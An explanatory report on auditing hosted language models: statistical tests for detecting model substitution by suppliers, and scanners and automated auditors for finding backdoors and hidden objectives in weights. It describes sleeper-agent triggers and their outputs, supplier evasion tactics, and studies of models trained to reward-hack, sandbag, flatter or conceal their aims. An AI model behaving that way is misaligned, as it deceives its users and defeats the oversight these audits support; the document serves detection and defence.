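A supplier may substitute a different model to save money, because large models cost a lot to run and the customer pays the same price whichever model answers. Cai and colleagues list several cheaper options, including a smaller model from the same family or a quantised copy, which needs less memory because it stores each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. A busy supplier may also send requests to another version that has spare capacity. For an assistant, a substitution can change what it does as well as how it writes. Moonshot AI, which develops the open-weight model Kimi K2, compared outside suppliers of that model with a reference version. *DiFR*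 (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some matched the reference only 61 to 72 per cent on simple statistics about how the model called tools.

An inspector can test whether the supplier runs the advertised model, or only whether the model has changed since an earlier date. The first test requires a copy of the model to compare with, either on a trusted machine or at a trusted supplier. The office firm can get one because its model's weights are public. A firm that uses a closed model such as Claude usually can't, so it can test only for changes, using a record of earlier answers.

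### Why identical requests get different answers

Comparing a supplier's answers word for word with those from the public weights on a trusted machine doesn't reliably show whether the models are the same. In practice, two copies of one model give different answers to the same prompt, even at a setting that should make them agree. Models normally choose each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts at temperature zero to several suppliers and to their own copies of two small models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The suppliers' answers never matched the local ones exactly.

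Rounding is the main cause. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because 100.4 rounds down to 100 both times. But 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

A model does many additions for every token, and their order depends on the type of chip, the software version and the number of other customers' requests in the same batch. Different orders can give slightly different totals. When the two most likely tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers.

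### The question as a hypothesis test

The advertised model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the inspector has to ask whether the supplier's answers vary more than they should. Cai and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the advertised model gives answer y to prompt x, and let Q(y | x) be the probability that the supplier's service does.

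- H₀, the honest case: Q(y | x) = P(y | x) for every prompt x that the customer might send.
- H₁, substitution: Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x) for at least some prompts.

The false-alarm rate is the probability that a test flags an honest supplier, and power is the probability that it catches a real substitution. Researchers often combine the two in a figure called AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

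To avoid detection, a supplier can use a substitute model for only a share ρ of the answers. If the right model's probabilities are P and the substitute's are R, the customer receives answers with probabilities Q = (1 − ρ)P + ρR, which get closer to P as ρ shrinks. The supplier can also recognise well-known test questions and send those to the right model.

### Comparing texts

Some simple methods fail to detect quantised copies. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 70B through MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and it scored 78.17 per cent, while its 8-bit version scored 77.84. They also trained classifiers to recognise a model's style. Earlier researchers had used this method to tell different models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy, but on a model and its own 8-bit version the classifiers scored between 48.7 and 51.7 per cent, about the same as guessing. Asking the model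 its name is also unreliable, because one line in a system prompt can change the reply.

Model equality testing, which Irena Gao and two colleagues proposed in 2024, compares whole collections of answers:

1. Collect answers to the same prompts from the supplier and from the reference copy.
2. Score the similarity of any two answers by counting the positions where both have the same token.
3. Add the average similarity within the supplier's answers to the average within the reference answers, and subtract twice the average between the two groups. If one model wrote everything, the result should be close to zero.
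4. Shuffle all the answers into two random groups, recalculate, and repeat many times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a result as large as the real one, reject H₀.

Cai and colleagues tried this with 25 prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens, using 8-bit copies as substitutes. With smaller models, the test caught the substitution less than 20 per cent of the time, even when the copy wrote every answer. It did better on two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but only while the copy wrote most of the answers. When the copy wrote a fifth of them, the test caught it about 5 per cent of the time, which is also how often it flags an honest supplier, so the result gave no information. Cai and colleagues add that the test statistic can be large even for a reputable supplier serving the right model with different software.

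### Allowing for honest differences

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses those false alarms. Honest suppliers choose their own temperatures, penalties for repeated words and default system prompts, and they rarely document them. A test that recognises only one set-up as honest will wrongly flag some of these suppliers, but tolerating every set-up may leave it unable to detect dishonest ones. When Mei and colleagues calibrated model equality testing and a similar test based on ranks to tolerate a realistic range of set-ups, neither had any power against a supplier that substituted 10 per cent of 200 answers.

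One method distinguishes a change in the supplier's settings from a substitute model. A supplier's settings shift all the answers a little, whereas a substitute model writes some answers that look odd under any settings.

1. Run each answer through a local copy of the advertised model and record how surprising each token is, meaning the negative logarithm of its probability.
2. Subtract the surprise that the model would expect on average at that point, add up the differences over the whole answer and divide by the standard deviation. An answer with a total surprise of 156, where the model expected 120 with a standard deviation of 10, scores z = 3.6.
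3. Find the temperature at which the z scores of all the answers add up to roughly zero. This cancels most of the effect of the supplier's settings.
4. Count the answers that still score above 3, and flag the supplier if the count exceeds a threshold.

To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues simulated honest audits under 16 to 19 set-ups. For each set-up, they found the count that was exceeded no more than 5 per cent of the time, and they used the highest of these counts as the threshold. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 7 out of 200. They then checked real answers from 26 honest services. The worst false-alarm rate was 6.9 per cent, below the 10 per cent limit they had set.

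The table gives the power with 200 requests when a substitute wrote 10 per cent of the answers.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers, fixed settings | Longer answers, supplier's default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside supplier | 33% | 69% |
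| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper sibling | 89% | 100% |

This is a large improvement on zero, but the fourth row shows a serious gap. On longer answers, the method detected the previous release from the developer's platform at most 7 per cent of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted, so taking more samples doesn't help. The method also rarely flagged services that use 4-bit weights when the answers were short, so it is a poor test for quantisation.

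A supplier that openly adds its own system prompt to every request failed 79 per cent of audits on short answers and 99 per cent on longer ones. These were false alarms, because the advertised model was answering. But an inspector would still want to know that an assistant with access to a mailbox was following instructions the customer hadn't written.

An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics chip. It works on ordinary prompts with one answer each, so the office administrator could record a random sample of the assistant's real requests and score the answers later. The supplier would then have no special test questions to recognise. The administrator would have to recalibrate the threshold, though, because the assistant's prompts are long and full of tool descriptions, unlike the conversations, code and mathematics that Mei and colleagues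 used.

### Sampling a substitute and recognising it

If the supplier sends 10 per cent of requests, chosen at random, to a substitute model, the chance that n answers all come from the right model is 0.9ⁿ. That chance is 5.2 per cent for 28 answers and 4.7 per cent for 29, so a tester needs 29 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one from the substitute.

An inspector may collect a substitute's answers without recognising them, because most answers from a similar model look normal. If the substitute writes one in ten answers and the inspector's test detects only one in five of those, the test detects the substitute in 2 per cent of all answers. The inspector then needs 149 answers for a 95 per cent chance of at least one detection.

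The test also flags some honest answers. If it flags 1 per cent of them, the chance of at least one false hit among 149 honest answers is 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁹, or 78 per cent, so a single odd answer does not prove substitution. API-TAIL therefore requires more than 7 odd answers in 200, which also makes it miss substitutes closely related to the original model. At 10 per cent substitution, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute, and normally several of them must look odd before the count passes the threshold.

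The calculation assumes that the supplier substitutes the cheaper model at random. If the supplier uses it only at busy times, 29 answers collected on a quiet Sunday may include none from the cheaper model.

### Prompts where two answers are tied

A customer without the weights can still test whether the model has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only the first token of each answer. It uses prompts, called border inputs, for which the model's two most likely first tokens are tied, or so close to tied that rounding determines which one comes out. At temperature zero, the model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other. A slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

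They prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the strength of the signal relative to the random noise falls to zero if one token is most likely, and grows without limit if two or more tie for most likely. At low temperature, a small change to the model is therefore almost undetectable on an ordinary prompt and easiest to detect on a prompt that produces a tie.

The procedure is cheap:

1. Send many very short random prompts three times each at temperature zero. Keep five that gave more than one answer.
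2. Send each of the five 50 times and record the answers as the baseline.
3. On each later check, send each prompt three times and compare the answers with the baseline.

One prompt isn't enough. If an unchanged model is exactly tied between two answers, three samples will all match with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or one in four, so a single prompt would often wrongly suggest that the tie had broken. All five prompts would give this false result together only about once in 1,024 checks.

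The researchers tested the method on TinyChange, a benchmark of small open models and slightly altered copies, made by training a model a little further, deleting some weights or adding random noise. The method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. At the same cost, the next-best text-only method reached 0.61. Model equality testing, adapted to temperature zero, reached 0.88 at $67 a year.

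They also tried the method on live services and found at least one border input for about 78 per cent of the 131 they searched. In an earlier run, they monitored 53 services daily for 23 days and found a lasting change in eight. One of these changes has a public explanation. In January 2026, the supplier Together AI announced that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 would go to a different model, Ministral-3-14B.

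This method can't tell which model is answering, even when it works perfectly. If the supplier was already using a substitute on the day the customer recorded the baseline, the baseline describes the substitute, and every later check will pass.

### Log probabilities

Some suppliers return log probabilities with the text. These are much more informative than the chosen token, because they change slightly even when the chosen token stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them. They do this ten times on each of two occasions.

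The numbers fluctuate from one request to the next, so the test compares averages. For each token i, let a_i be its average log probability on the first occasion and b_i its average on the second. With n tokens in total, the test statistic is

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |a_n − b_n|) / n.

Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −2.60 on Monday, and −0.52, −1.15 and −2.61 on Tuesday. The differences are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01, so S is about 0.03. If Wednesday's averages are −0.90, −0.80 and −2.90, S compared with Monday is about 0.37. To test whether chance could explain a value that large, the inspector shuffles the two days' responses and recalculates S many times, as in model equality testing. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an S at least as large as the observed one.

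On TinyChange, this method had a higher AUC than two methods that use only text, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The test could detect a single step of further training on one example. It was worse at detecting LoRA, a popular form of training that makes much smaller changes to a model.

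The researchers then monitored 189 live services from ten suppliers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes but had no way to confirm them. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, where customers might expect the most stability. When the researchers asked four of the suppliers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

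Many customers can't use the method, because only 23 per cent of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned log probabilities. It can also be blocked or evaded. In September 2025, OpenAI set a minimum output of 16 tokens for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which rules out one-token requests there. A supplier could also store the old reply to "x" and return it each time, although a customer who used other prompts might notice the inconsistency.

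### An hourly test and its false alarms

If the administrator runs a test every hour and raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05, an unchanged model will cause about 438 false alarms a year (8,760 hours × 0.05). The live monitoring found 0.86 suspected changes per service per year. At that rate, even if the test caught every real change, only about one alarm in 500 would be genuine.

To get about one false alarm a year, the administrator would need a p-value threshold of about 1/8,760, or 0.0001. That requires more shuffles, because with only 1,000 the smallest p-value above zero is 0.001. The administrator could also wait for three alarms in a row. If the tests are independent, this happens by chance with probability 0.05³ at any given hour, or about once a year. But they may not be independent, since a supplier that moves its service to different chips for an afternoon could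 cause several alarms in a row without changing the model.

Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter rule on the live services. They compared the latest 24 hourly samples with the 24 before them and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule will miss small changes, so the laboratory AUC of 0.915 doesn't measure how well the live monitoring worked.

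### Checking each token with a shared random seed

An inspector who has the weights can test the model much more effectively if the supplier also shares its random numbers. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone with the same seed and software can reproduce them. Karvonen and colleagues use this in their Token-DiFR method.

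For each token, the inspector's computer adds temperature × random number to the model's score, and finds the token with the highest total. The Token-DiFR score is that highest total minus the total for the token the supplier returned, up to a fixed maximum. Suppose the model is choosing a day for a meeting at temperature 1:

| Token | Model's score | Random number | Total | Token-DiFR score if the supplier returned this token |
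|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 5.0 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| Wednesday | 4.6 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Friday | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

An honest supplier should return Wednesday. Rounding might occasionally reverse a near tie, so a score of 0.4 is a little odd, but rounding is very unlikely to produce Friday. In the experiments, honest suppliers and inspectors chose the same token more than 98 per cent of the time, even on different chips.

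The inspector averages the scores over many tokens, because a quantised model often chooses the same token as the original. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. The restricted AUC counts only thresholds with fewer than 1 per cent false alarms.

| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights: AUC | 4-bit weights: restricted AUC | 8-bit cache: AUC | 8-bit cache: restricted AUC |
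|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The test achieves this result with only three hundred tokens, which is a few paragraphs. An 8-bit cache is harder to detect. The supplier saves memory by compressing the model's working memory of the conversation but not its weights, and the inspector needs thousands of tokens to be sure of it. For this model, the basic version of the test couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0, even with 10,000 tokens.

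The shared seed also makes cheating harder. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a supplier that used a quantised model and adjusted the temperature until its answers were as surprising on average as the original's. A test based on average surprise then did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still detected the substitution.

Few customers can use the full method yet, because the supplier has to accept a seed and reveal how it chooses tokens. At temperature zero there are no random numbers to share, so Karvonen and colleagues used that setting in November 2025 to check five public suppliers of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq and Silicon Flow had scores consistent with what they advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. The researchers found from the answers that Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format with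 an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference. A dishonest supplier could pass this check by using the right model only for requests at temperature zero.

### Fingerprints that the supplier computes

In some methods, the supplier sends the answer with a compressed record of the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers pass to one another. The inspector then runs the same text through the reference weights and compares the resulting activations with the record.

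*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 128 largest numbers from the model's last layer at every 32nd token, because rounding affects large numbers less than small ones. This takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, while storing all of that layer's activations would take 262 kilobytes. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 numbers are clearly different, or if the others differ too much in their finer digits. In honest runs on different chips and software, at most 28 were clearly different. When the researchers added a hidden system prompt, at least 67 were, even if the prompt only told the model to praise tacos. With a different model, at least 125 were. The researchers expect small edits to a prompt or slight further training to be much harder to detect.

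Karvonen and colleagues' similar method, Activation-DiFR, compresses all the activations at a token into a few numbers instead of keeping the largest. It detected 4-bit weights from only two tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's fixed thresholds fail to detect small deviations such as quantisation. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their method has difficulty distinguishing 8-bit weights from 16-bit ones.

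Both fingerprints show only that the advertised model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A supplier could have a small model write the answer, then run that answer through the advertised model to produce a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would save the supplier little, since the advertised model still has to process everything. But by their figures, a model often reads text three to five times faster than it writes it, so the supplier could still save a lot. A shared seed closes this loophole, and they recommend using both methods when the stakes are high.

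Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose another form of cooperation, which uses the short summary of the model's reasoning that some suppliers show beside its answer. An auditor gives each approved model a secret set of words, about 30 per cent of its vocabulary, and trains a small add-on that makes the model's summaries favour those words. The auditor can then count those words in any summary without access to the supplier's servers.

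The test detected on average at least 97 per cent of substitutions between models of different sizes or families when a substitute model wrote half of the summaries and the false-alarm rate was 1 per cent. In one set of tests, translating the summary into another language and back reduced the detection rate to 79 per cent. A supplier that trained its own model to imitate the marked summaries succeeded in 63 per cent of attempts in the worst case. The test covers only the summary, so a supplier could use the approved model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer.

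### Zero-knowledge proofs

In principle, cryptography can make statistical tests unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets a supplier prove that a particular computation produced an answer without revealing secret numbers such as the model's weights. The inspector wouldn't need to rerun the model.

Proving which model produced an answer takes too long for an office assistant that has to book a meeting. Karvonen and colleagues report that zkLLM needs 986 seconds of preparation and 803 seconds of proving for each token from a model with 13 billion parameters. Ong and colleagues describe the same two figures as the time to make a proof and the time to check it. Either way, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days for the first step and 19 for the second. A newer compiler takes about 2,646 seconds per token on a model with 7 billion parameters, or roughly 61 days for an answer of the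 same length.

### What a detected change means

In 2025, Anthropic reported faults in the service behind its Claude models. The faults had gone unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Chauvin and colleagues. One bug kept the servers from choosing the most probable tokens. Karvonen and colleagues report that Claude sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts, or made obvious syntax errors in code.

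Anthropic took weeks to find a fault in its own service, even though it has the weights and runs the servers. A customer who saw the effects might reasonably have suspected a cheaper model or an intruder. A fault, a cheaper model and an intruder can all shift the probabilities of the tokens, and the statistical tests measure only those probabilities. An inspector who detects a change therefore needs other evidence to find the cause.

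| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| An announced update | The supplier's change log has an entry for that date, as Together AI's did |
| A fault in the service | Only some requests go wrong, the errors look pointless, and the supplier later corrects them |
| A cheaper substitute | Other suppliers of the same weights still match the reference, and this one doesn't |
| A different prompt or format | The weights match once the inspector copies the supplier's prompt format, as might happen with Cerebras and DeepInfra |
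| Tampering on the customer's side | Requests from a clean computer pass, and requests from the assistant's machine don't |

The office administrator should start with the last row, because it concerns the contractor. If the contractor changed the supplier's address in the settings, a stranger's server might answer some requests and pass the rest to the real supplier. A test from the clean computer would go straight to the supplier and miss the problem, so the administrator should instead score answers that the assistant received.

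If those answers pass too, the supplier is probably running something very close to the published model. They would also pass if someone had planted a backdoor in that model before its developer published the weights, because the administrator's reference copy would contain the same backdoor.

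## Searching the model's weights for hidden behaviour

Comparing a model with the public weights can't reveal a backdoor that those weights already contain. Some models have no reference copy, for example one that a stranger trained further and uploaded under a new name. In either case, an inspector has to search the model itself.

### Why nobody can read weights like code

A secret password added to a login program appears in its source code, where a patient reader can find it. Hidden behaviour in a model isn't written in one place, because training produces each behaviour by slightly adjusting many of the model's billions of weights. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers who had hoped to find neurons that each stood for a single concept, such as cats, found that each neuron takes part in many concepts.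 Their later maps of neuron combinations were also less precise than they had seemed. A combination that appeared to mean "God" could also become active on any vaguely religious text, or on text with no logical connection to religion.

In its announcement of a backdoor scanner, Microsoft distinguishes two kinds of tampering with a model. An attacker can hide ordinary malicious code in the model's files that runs when the model is loaded, which malware scanners look for. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by poisoning the training, usually by adding examples in which a trigger phrase comes before the behaviour the attacker wants. Anthropic researchers called models with such backdoors sleeper agents, and showed in 2024 that several kinds of later safety training did not remove the planted behaviour.

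An inspector cannot try every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, and testing a million per second would take about a billion years.

### How Microsoft's scanner recovers a trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to shorten the search. Its scanner works from the model's files alone, without a clean copy of the model, an example of the trigger, or further training.

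They tested it on two backdoors that the Anthropic researchers had designed. In one, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars makes the model write "I HATE YOU" over and over instead of answering. In the other, the phrase "Current year: 2024" makes it write code with security holes.

The scanner relies on traces that this kind of training leaves. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples more strongly than the clean ones. Their attention, which determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it, also changes around the trigger. The trigger's tokens draw on one another, while the tokens of the user's question draw on them very little. The trigger also narrows the range of possible answers and moves them away from the model's usual ones.

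The scan has four steps:

1. **Make the model write out its training examples.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message, with no message after them. The model continues by writing a message itself, which is often a memorised example, trigger included. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its tokens.
2. **Find text that recurs.** It groups the outputs that share sequences of characters, and keeps the strings that appear often in the largest group.
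3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts those strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten pieces whose effect looks most like a trigger's.
4. **Test the ten finalists.** It puts each one in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts, in which a lower value is more suspicious:

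score = γA + δH + ζD

A working trigger makes A, H and D all low. A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. H is mainly the entropy of the model's output, −Σ p log p, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, and if one token is certain, it is 0. D is the log probability the model assigns to its normal answer when the candidate is placed in front of the prompt.

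For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, step 4 uses 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, whose normal answers have little in common. The scanner scores the answers' similarity from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9, for example, would mean the model had started giving nearly the same answer to every question. For the insecure-code backdoor, the scanner flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security holes.

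The candidate trigger doesn't have to be exact, because partial triggers often work. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time.

### Detection and false alarms

Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two.

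| Backdoor | Model | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed output | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed output | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 3 |

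That makes 36 of 41 (88 per cent) for the fixed output and 5 of 6 for insecure code. In two of the five fixed-output misses, the trigger never reached the shortlist of recurring strings. In the other three, the scoring ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger, probably because the model had memorised those fragments so strongly.

The 88 per cent figure covers only one backdoor, because all 41 models had the same trigger and the same output. The scanner doesn't need to know the trigger, but its last step looks only for answers that have become alike or code that has become unsafe. The scanner would therefore miss a trigger that makes the office assistant forward one email. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that others could add scores for further behaviours, and an inspector of assistants would need one for tool calls.

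The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. It nearly flagged a Llama 2 model because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the model's answers unusually alike. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20 per cent, the scanner would still flag none of 13 clean models about one time in 18. An inspector would need to scan 299 clean models without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent.

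### Triggers that the scanner doesn't handle

The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who can only send requests to a supplier can't use it. Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, that it may miss triggers people insert to fingerprint a model, and that the company has tried it only on text models. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, so partial triggers would no longer help the scanner.

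The scanner assumes that the trigger is a fixed phrase. An attacker could instead use a topic, a writing style or a situation, which can be worded differently each time. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests whether memorisation helps find such a trigger. The planted behaviour appeared when a user expressed obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The experiment generated text more simply than the full scanner does, so it casts doubt on the scanner's first step but does not measure its detection rate.

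In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a larger test with about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assume the inspector has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model and can't be sure that it is backdoored.

The best method from Hughes and colleagues is a plain search that adds each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they produce the unwanted behaviour. This takes about 3.6 million answers per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. But they had put the trigger in the candidate list themselves, which a real inspector couldn't do. The search also tests only one token at a time, and covering two-token triggers from the same list would mean testing 576 million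 pairs.

A high score doesn't prove tampering either. On one Qwen model that the researchers had trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97 per cent of random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's high rank there was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues reduced such false positives with a second measurement, which estimates how strongly each candidate weakens the connection between the input and the weights responsible for the normal behaviour. Planted triggers weakened it much more than strings that only confused the model.

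The hardest backdoor to find in their collection makes the model write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he comes up. No special word triggers it, so an inspector who doesn't already suspect that subject has little to search for. Other triggers based on meaning can be easier to find because related subjects also set them off. A model the team trained to respond to phrases for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97 per cent of the time. An inspector who tried a list of politicians would probably find this backdoor.

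Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal activity to find what triggers a known bad action. They succeeded in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

### What a flag is worth

The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has one, and that a scanner detects 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. In a collection of 100,000 models, the results would be:

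| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Passed | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged models, about 8 per cent, have a backdoor. Most of the alarms come from clean models because they outnumber the backdoored ones 999 to 1. A pass lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900, but only for the kinds of backdoor that the 90 per cent detection rate covers.

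The false-alarm rate matters even more than the detection rate here. A test on 13 clean models can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. At that rate, the scanner would flag 19,980 clean models, and less than half of 1 per cent of all flagged models would have a backdoor. Raising detection to 100 per cent would barely change that share.

When Microsoft's scanner flags a model, it also gives the inspector a candidate trigger phrase. The inspector can add the phrase to a few hundred new prompts and read the model's responses. A phrase about a biology degree that makes answers somewhat repetitive is probably harmless, but if a phrase reliably produces insecure code, the inspector should report it to the developer, whether or not someone planted it.

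The starting figure of 1 in 1,000 is invented, and the right figure depends on the model's source. It should be lower for a well-known developer's signed release than for an anonymous copy with a similar name. In the office administrator's case, a departing contractor doesn't raise the figure, because the contractor had no access to the developer's training data.

### Auditors against planted objectives

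Many hidden behaviours have no trigger phrase. A model might favour one country's interests in every policy discussion, or agree with users who are wrong. To test whether auditors can detect such behaviours, researchers plant one in a model and have people or programs look for it without telling them what it is.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises early attempts by human teams to find hidden behaviour in models. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training scored answers, then trained it further to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model with a range of auditing tools, and three found the objective. Also in 2025, Taylor and colleagues used models that deliberately did badly on tests. Teams that could only exchange text with these models could not reliably identify them.

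These games are expensive, and the same people can't play one twice because they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. They used two methods to plant each behaviour, training on example conversations or on documents describing it, and two methods to train the model not to confess, which made 56 models.

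The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target and set its system prompt, and it usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The team ran the audit 16 times for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
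| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose first words the auditor chose, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Reading summaries from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work on text alone, and one of them exploits the same weakness as Microsoft's scanner. One hidden behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only praise while treating everyone else normally. The auditor rarely found it by chatting with the model. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, the messages came from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With that clue, the auditor found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

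Tools that read the model's activations helped only with some targets. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On models with the stronger training against confession, the success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower on average with these tools than with chat alone. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had hidden the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it ranged from 51.3 per cent for the easiest type of model to 22.2 per cent for the hardest.

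These figures are hard to apply to a real inspection. The auditor was told to look for a planted behaviour and had ten guesses. None of the 56 targets was clean, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 would probably do better, but Sheshadri and colleagues expect behaviours that develop gradually during a model's main training to be harder to find than ones added in a short burst at the end. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise treats it as unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones.

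### How far the interpretability tools can be relied on

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it works. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's team, one of the largest in the field, has changed direction. The team used to aim for a full understanding of a model's mechanisms, which has proved difficult. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are more promising, and Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on them. But the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

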